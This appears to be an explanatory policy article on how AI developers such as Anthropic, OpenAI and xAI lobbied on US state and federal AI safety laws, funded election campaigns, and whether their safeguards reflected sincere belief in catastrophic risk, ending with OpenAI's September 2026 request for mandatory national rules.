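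Anthropic opposed SB 3444 and supported SB 3261, which would have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. SB 3261 may have exposed Anthropic to relatively little liability, because the company doesn't allow people under 18 to use its chatbot. It would have exposed OpenAI, which offers a product for teenagers, to far more claims.

Elon Musk and his companies come closer to supporting safeguards against catastrophic risks while opposing those against present harms. Musk publicly supported SB 1047 in 2024, but his company xAI sued in 2026 to block Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination. One company's record can't establish a rule for the industry, but it shows that developers' interests differ.

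### Money in elections

People in the industry have also funded political campaigns on the opposing side. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that opposes strict state regulation, reported raising $125 million in 2025. Its main backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. The group campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress. Meta set up its own committees for state elections.

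Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The larger sum on the other side suggests that legislators who propose strict rules for frontier models face a serious political risk. That sum doesn't show how many votes the money changed. Donors may also care more about the total burden of state regulation than about any one hazard.

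### Whether developers believed in the risk

Another explanation is that founders and employees adopted safeguards because they feared a disaster. In February 2015, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He had not yet helped found OpenAI, so he had no AI company to protect from regulation. Anthropic wrote in a July 2024 letter that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks. A company trying to persuade legislators that self-regulation was enough would be unlikely to argue this.

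Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he believed this would cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take such shares back. In June 2024, current and former OpenAI employees warned in an open letter that AI companies have "financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recounts. Their belief in the danger supports the sincere-belief explanation, but they were also saying that belief had not been enough to govern OpenAI's conduct.

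Safeguards adopted when the threat of regulation was falling provide a better test. On May 22, 2025, Anthropic applied its stronger biological safeguards to Claude Opus 4. On the same day, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate later removed that provision, but on that day a company concerned only with heading off American legislation had little reason to tighten its rules. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic acted out of belief in the risk, because European obligations were due to begin ten weeks later and business customers may also have wanted safer models.

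Companies' public arguments changed with the political climate. Axios (2025) reported that by March 2025 leading AI companies had moved from asking for regulation and warning of dangers to promoting growth and competition with China. The models had not become less dangerous, but President Trump had taken office that January.

After the Hugging Face attack, Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that the industry might have to pace development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). By then he had more reason to be afraid, but also more legal trouble to manage. Developers probably built these safeguards largely because they believed the risks were real, while their financial interests better explain which laws they accepted.

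### OpenAI's request for national rules

On September 9, 2026, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory rules. Its requests, described by Lehane (2026) in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, included common testing and independent-assessment requirements, incident reports, stronger cybersecurity, and monitoring by developers for misaligned behaviour in models. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) says the company also sought compulsory alignment tests before deployment. Lehane did not propose a right for injured people to sue.

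OpenAI said it had reconsidered some bills because of a recent jump in AI capabilities. In August, it had already asked California to toughen SB 53, in part by requiring monitoring during training. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company had lobbied against the law a year earlier.

Critics suspect that OpenAI wants rules its competitors can't afford. If compliance cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with $500 million in annual revenue would spend 4% of it on compliance, while one with $20 billion would spend only 0.1%. Darren Kimura, whose company specialises in AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such costs could form a "moat" around OpenAI, but added that the protections might still be needed. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*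 attributes a similar complaint to critics close to the White House.

Lehane answers that the rules should apply only to the few well-resourced laboratories with the most capable models. That would exempt start-ups, but not a medium-sized company trying to catch up with OpenAI. OpenAI had other reasons to want public trust in September. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, and it faced dozens of lawsuits.

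OpenAI would also gain from replacing several state laws with one federal law. In its June agenda, it supported overriding state laws on the same frontier risks once Congress passed a comprehensive framework. The full September list would impose stricter duties on developers than SB 53 does, but if Congress adopted a weak version and still overrode the states, OpenAI could have fewer obligations than before it asked to be regulated.
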